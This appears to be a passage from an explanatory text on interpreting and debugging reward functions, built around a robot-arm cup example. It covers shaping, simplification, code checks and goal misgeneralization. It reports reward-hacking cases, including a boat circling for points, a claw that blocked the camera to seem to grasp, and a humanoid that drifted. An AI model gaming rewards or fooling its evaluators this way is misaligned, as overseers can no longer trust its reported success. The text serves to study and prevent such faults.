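| (1, 1) | −3 | −5 |
| (3, 0) | −3 | −15 |
| (−1, 2) | −3 | +5 |

The first set of weights penalizes both spilling and jerking, while the second penalizes only spilling. The third rewards spilling, so an arm trained on it could earn points by slowly pouring the water onto the floor. Any weights fit if the spill weight plus twice the jerk weight equals 3, and more trips of the same kind won't narrow the choice.

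Fitting software usually returns only one answer. If it is designed to choose small weights, as much software is, it might return (0.6, 1.2), the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The ratio between these weights comes from that design and the scales of the two features, but an engineer could easily read it as evidence that people mind jerking twice as much as spilling.

In real data the two features would be only roughly proportional, so a single set of weights would fit best. But small random differences between trips could determine those weights, and even their signs. An engineer can check for this by refitting the weights on random halves of the data and seeing how much they change. Collecting a trip that separates the features, such as a smooth one that spills, would fix the problem. Data from other tasks can also help if the features vary separately there.

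Hand-written terms can overlap too. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. Both terms count damage to the car, so neither weight alone shows how heavily the reward penalizes that damage. They suggest moving the shared part into its own term or removing it from one of the two.

### Different rewards with the same best behavior

Even unlimited demonstrations leave some ambiguity, because two rewards can look very different and still favor the same behavior. Potential-based shaping, the method that rewards progress within a stage, shows how. It adds the discounted change in Φ, also called the potential, which can be any function that gives each state a number:

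R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step and s′ is the state after it. Over a whole run, the discounted rewards add up to

Σ γ^t R′_t = Σ γ^t R_t + Σ γ^(t+1) Φ(s_(t+1)) − Σ γ^t Φ(s_t)

The last two sums contain the same numbers, except that the final one also includes Φ(s_0), the potential of the starting state. If Φ is zero once the run ends, everything else cancels:

shaped return = original return − Φ(s_0)

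The policy doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount. The same calculation from any later state gives

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping lowers the Q-values of all the actions in a state equally, so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, could make the wrong policy optimal unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves.

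Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the paper, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point by going forward and back, and can repeat this indefinitely. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, a step back loses 4 points and the pair of steps loses 2. Klassen quotes a similar result from a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalised for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

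Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the original reward but starts with Q-values based on the potential. Shaping therefore works like a first guess about which states are good. A good guess can speed up learning a great deal without changing which policy is optimal.

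However, a plot of the rewards can change completely. Suppose the cup-carrying arm receives a reward of 10 for delivering the cup and no other reward, without discounting. An engineer adds a potential that is 3 when the cup is on the table, 9 when it is lifted, 1 when it is halfway to the shelf and 0 after the run ends.

| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
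| Lift the cup | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Carry it halfway | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Put it on the shelf | +10 | −1 | +9 |
| Total | +10 | −3 | +7 |

The reward does not discourage carrying, though someone reading the last column might conclude that it does. An arm that lifts the cup and then gives up, ending the run, receives +6 and −9, for a total of −3, so delivering the cup still earns 10 more than giving up, as before.

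The standard formulas for fitting rewards to demonstrations and comparisons depend only on differences in return. Complete trips from the same starting state therefore can't show whether a person had the original or the shaped reward in mind.

A term's name may not show whether the term is potential-based. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* illustrates two forms of a tracking term, one that rewards the current value and one that rewards improvement. Both could appear in a log as "tracking", but only the second leaves the best policy unchanged.

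### Simplifying a reward before reading it

If many equivalent rewards exist, an engineer can look for the one that is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do this by searching for a potential that makes the reward as simple as possible:

choose Φ to minimize the average of J(R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

J measures complexity. One version uses the absolute size of the reward, which favors rewards that are zero at most steps. Another uses the difference between rewards at neighboring steps, which favors rewards that change smoothly. Jenner and Gleave recommend trying several versions, since each captures only one way for a reward to be simple. The search needs only the reward's outputs, so the reward can be a neural network or written code.

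For the cup, the shaped rewards for lifting, carrying, placing and giving up have a total absolute size of 32. The original rewards have a total of 10, the lowest possible, so the search would rank them above the shaped ones. But it could also return rewards of 0 for every step of a delivery and −10 for giving up after lifting the cup, which are equivalent to the original rewards and just as simple. If the engineer ran the search only on successful trips, it could return zero everywhere, because the penalty for giving up would never appear in the data. The data therefore needs to include failed trips.

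Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square. They disguised the reward with three potentials, one of them random, and the method recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also worked on a reward for following a particular path to the goal.

Rewards learned by neural networks were much harder to simplify. On the grid, rewards learned from comparisons still looked very noisy afterward, though the goal was sometimes easier to see. Rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true one. On a task where a car must climb out of a valley, the method made learned rewards significantly simpler but did not remove all the noise. When Jenner and Gleave disguised the true reward for that task, the method recovered a clean version, so they concluded that the remaining noise probably reflected real errors in the learned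 rewards.

The method can therefore help find faults as well as tidy plots, because any part of the reward that no potential can remove may affect behavior. However, Jenner and Gleave judged simplicity from the plots and didn't test whether other people understood the simplified rewards better. They also note that equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from, so a robot trained on the original may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

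### When a name and its code disagree

A name is only a label, and the code under it may calculate something else. GPT-4o, for example, wrote a stage called "grasp object" whose progress depended on the gripper's height. Here is an invented spill term for the cup with two less obvious mistakes:

```python
def spill(state):
    if not state.cup_in_gripper:
        return 0
    return state.water_ml - state.start_ml
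```

The designer wanted to penalize only the water lost during each step, but at every step the code penalizes all the water lost so far. It also applies no penalty when the cup is out of the gripper, perhaps because the designer wanted to ignore the time before the arm picks up the cup.

The cheapest check is to run the term on a few test states for which the engineer has already written down the right answer.

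| Test state | Right answer | Code returns |
|---|---|---|
| Full cup in the gripper | 0 | 0 |
| Cup in the gripper, 3 ml lost earlier, none now | 0 | −3 |
| Cup just dropped, 250 ml lost | −250 | 0 |

A counterfactual trajectory shows the mistakes' combined effect. The engineer takes a real run, changes what the arm does from some point on, and compares the rewards. Suppose the arm has carried the cup halfway and lost 3 millilitres. If it carries the cup gently for the remaining 50 steps, the spill term adds −3 at each step, or −150 in total. With the original weight of 2, this lowers the reward by 300 points, while the remaining progress adds only 50. If the arm drops the cup instead, it receives no further penalty, so the term called "spill" makes dropping the cup the higher-scoring choice.

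An ablation can show whether a term that misstates the objective affects the learned behavior. If the arm drops fewer cups after retraining without the spill term, the term was probably causing the drops. The other checks take less work, so it makes sense to try them first.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates the choice of counterfactuals for learned rewards. Its system looks for a pair of trajectories that start in the same state, and shows the average reward of each. It favors pairs that are short and similar but have very different rewards. It also favors starting points where the policy is much more likely to take some actions than others, alternatives that the policy might plausibly take, and pairs unlike those already shown.

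One study tested explanations of a reward function in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. A neural network stood in for a human reader and learned to predict the reward from the explanations. Its predictions for new trajectories improved but were not perfect. This result does not establish how much a person would learn from the explanations.

Average rewards can also mislead when the two trajectories differ in length, as with the brisk and gentle cup trips, so an engineer should compare the returns too.

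### Finding out what a learned reward computes

When a neural network computes a term, an engineer has no code to read line by line. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps to see which pixels most affected the reward. They guessed from the maps what the network was doing, then tested the guess with counterfactual inputs they had made up.

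In one gridworld, the goal was a block in one of two corners, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. The reward network received an image from before each step and one from after it. The saliency map showed that the network mostly ignored the first image, although the obvious way to calculate the reward is to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was giving a reward whenever no goal was visible in the second image, since the agent hides the goal by covering it.

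The made-up inputs supported this guess. When the researchers deleted the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal and the agent covered one of the two, the reward was close to 0. With many goals, it was strongly negative. On ordinary runs, the network's output had closely matched the true reward.

A policy trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a version of the task with two goals. In that version, the network's outputs were quite different from the true rewards but still rewarded reaching a goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed every goal, because the agent would go straight to it.

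A similar pattern appeared in the submarine game Seaquest, where the reward network responded mainly to the score display. Hiding the display made its rewards much noisier, yet a policy trained on them scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Saliency can therefore reveal a dependence that matters, but it also flags many changes in reward that barely affect behavior. Reward shaping can even change every reward without changing the best policy.

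Even an exact breakdown of a learned score can mislead. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied two reward models for language models. These networks score written answers, and in each one, 64 internal components add to a running total from which the score is calculated. An engineer can therefore divide the score into contributions, much like the terms of a written reward.

Nadaf compared these contributions with the results of a causal test. For a pair of answers, the test replaces one component's output for the better answer with its output for the worse one, reruns the rest of the model, and measures how much the score changes. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other.

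In one comparison of helpful answers, the component with the largest contribution was near the end of the network, but replacing its output had almost no effect. The component with the largest effect when replaced was in the first layer. Early components can have large effects because all the later ones build on their output. A late component might also contribute about the same amount to both answers, just as the effort of holding up a cup is about the same for every action.

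The causal test used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, so the correlations could change a lot with more data. It also used language-model reward models, not robot rewards. In a hand-written robot reward, the terms usually don't feed into one another, so removing one changes the reward by exactly its contribution. But if a robot's reward comes from a large neural network, the parts with the largest contributions may not matter most.

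### What the list leaves out

A list of terms shows what the designer measured, and a reader can easily miss what was left out. Anything left out doesn't affect the reward. If the cup's reward has no term for the other cups on the shelf, the arm can knock them over without losing any reward.

Bora explains why a missing term can lead to extreme behavior. If no term covers a joint's angle, any small side effect of moving the joint can decide where it ends up. For example, if balance improves slightly the further the joint turns, training pushes the joint to its limit. The humanoid that walked with its waist twisted by 45 degrees fits this explanation. Bora's remedy is to give every joint either a penalty for leaving its normal position or a target angle to follow. In the final version, the waist has a target angle.

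An engineer can check a reward for omissions by listing the outcomes that matter before reading it. Knox and colleagues suggest considering everyone with a stake in the result, which for a car includes pedestrians and nearby residents as well as passengers. The engineer may not think of every outcome, so this check works best alongside videos of the trained robot.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions. In one, a robot claw was trained to grasp an object using people's choices between pairs of video clips. The people saw the scene from only one angle, and the robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The name "grasping" described what the people thought they were judging,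 but nothing in the training measured whether the claw was holding anything.

Some requirements are enforced outside the reward. Simulated walking tasks, for example, often end a run when the robot's torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues describe a team that removed this rule while searching for a wide variety of walking styles. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. Someone reading only the reward terms might not realize that the ending rule had been keeping the robot upright.

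### Sound terms that combine into a loophole

Each term in a reward can be reasonable on its own while their sum still leaves a loophole. Suppose an engineer changes the cup's progress term so that it rewards distance gained but doesn't penalize distance lost, and leaves the spill and effort terms the same. The change seems sensible because the arm may need to back away from an obstacle.

A gentle step forward earns 1.0 for progress and loses 0.15 for effort, for a total of +0.85. A step back now costs only the effort, −0.15. Just before the shelf, the arm can finish the trip for 0.85, or it can step back and forward forever. With γ = 0.99, the second choice has a return of

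(−0.15 + 0.99 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 35

The best policy therefore carries the cup almost to the shelf and never delivers it. The package reward from the Reward Design Agent had a similar fault, because waiting beside the target could earn more than finishing. A delivery bonus would close the loophole only if it exceeded about 34 points. Restoring the penalty for lost distance is simpler, so that each step back and forward loses 0.30 in total.

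Knox and colleagues describe a test for loopholes like this one. The engineer takes a run with bad behavior and edits it as little as possible to remove that behavior. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. For the cup, the edited run would match the original up to the last step and then place the cup on the shelf. The test needs a run that already shows the fault, so it is most useful after a first round of training.

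Bora found a subtler loophole in a humanoid that was supposed to stand still when its commanded speed was zero. Its reward used a common exponential kernel for speed:

exp(−v²/0.5²)

At a drift of 0.2 metres per second, the robot still received 85 per cent of the maximum reward. More importantly, the reward curve is flat at zero drift. Halving a small drift cuts the lost reward to about a quarter, so a very slow drift loses very little. If creeping forward makes balancing even slightly easier, some drift earns more reward overall than none. The trained robot crept forward whenever its command was to stand still.

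Bora added a penalty proportional to speed that applied only when the command was zero. Unlike the kernel, this penalty has a slope even at the smallest speeds, so it can outweigh a small benefit from drifting. With a weight of 1.5, it reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. The problem came from the kernel's shape and from a benefit that none of the reward terms described, even though the kernel's formula was correct and its name was accurate.

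Loopholes in a reward also depend on the environment. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, circled there without finishing the race, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward without considering its environment. An engineer who moves a tested reward to a new robot or room therefore needs to test it again.

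### A policy with a different goal

Even when the reward is correct, the policy can also learn a different goal. Suppose a red mat lies on the target shelf in every training run. An arm that has learned to put the cup on the shelf behaves the same way as one that has learned to put it on the red mat, and both earn the same reward. If someone later moves the mat to the floor, the second arm may put the cup there.

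Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because putting the cup on the floor would score badly on the written reward. It also differs from causal confusion in a learned reward, where the score itself depends on the wrong feature.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents learn to pursue when several goals would fit their training. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents trained with one goal object throughout, while others trained with one object for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more.

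The researchers then put 108 trained agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Many pairs included colors or shapes that the agents had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in the training determined which object they should choose. Scores fitted to some of the pairs, with one score per object, correctly predicted in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs which object an agent would reach more often.

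Shape usually affected these choices more than color. An agent trained to reach a red cross might head for a blue cross rather than a red ring, even though its reward did not favor either feature over the other. Agents also continued to favor features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents favored it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the two training stages could significantly change what an agent preferred.

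The experiment used simple mazes, and a robot's sensors and training could favor different features. But it shows that two agents can finish training on the same reward and still have different preferences. Many robot policies now start from large pretrained models, so their earlier training may have a similar effect. An engineer who reads only the final reward can't tell what earlier training the policy had or which feature it has learned to follow.

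The problem may not show up in the training logs either. In the mat example, both arms earn the full score on every term. Component Q-values describe the current policy, but the critic that estimates them has learned from the same runs, so it might predict a successful delivery even as the arm carries the cup to a mat on the floor. The direct test is to change one feature at a time, for example by moving the mat and leaving the shelf where it is.

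Including a few such situations in training may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average return can still produce the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. If the mat is somewhere else in one training run out of 1,000, an arm that always follows the mat fails only 0.1 per cent of its deliveries. Correcting that error would raise the average return so little that training may leave it in place.

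The paper's alternative is to minimize the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the policy's own. An arm that follows the mat has a large regret whenever the mat is on the floor, so training concentrates on those cases even if they are rare. The paper proves that a policy that nearly minimizes this regret is robust to goal misgeneralization. For the cup, this could work only if the simulator can move the mat away from the shelf, so someone must have anticipated that the mat might move.
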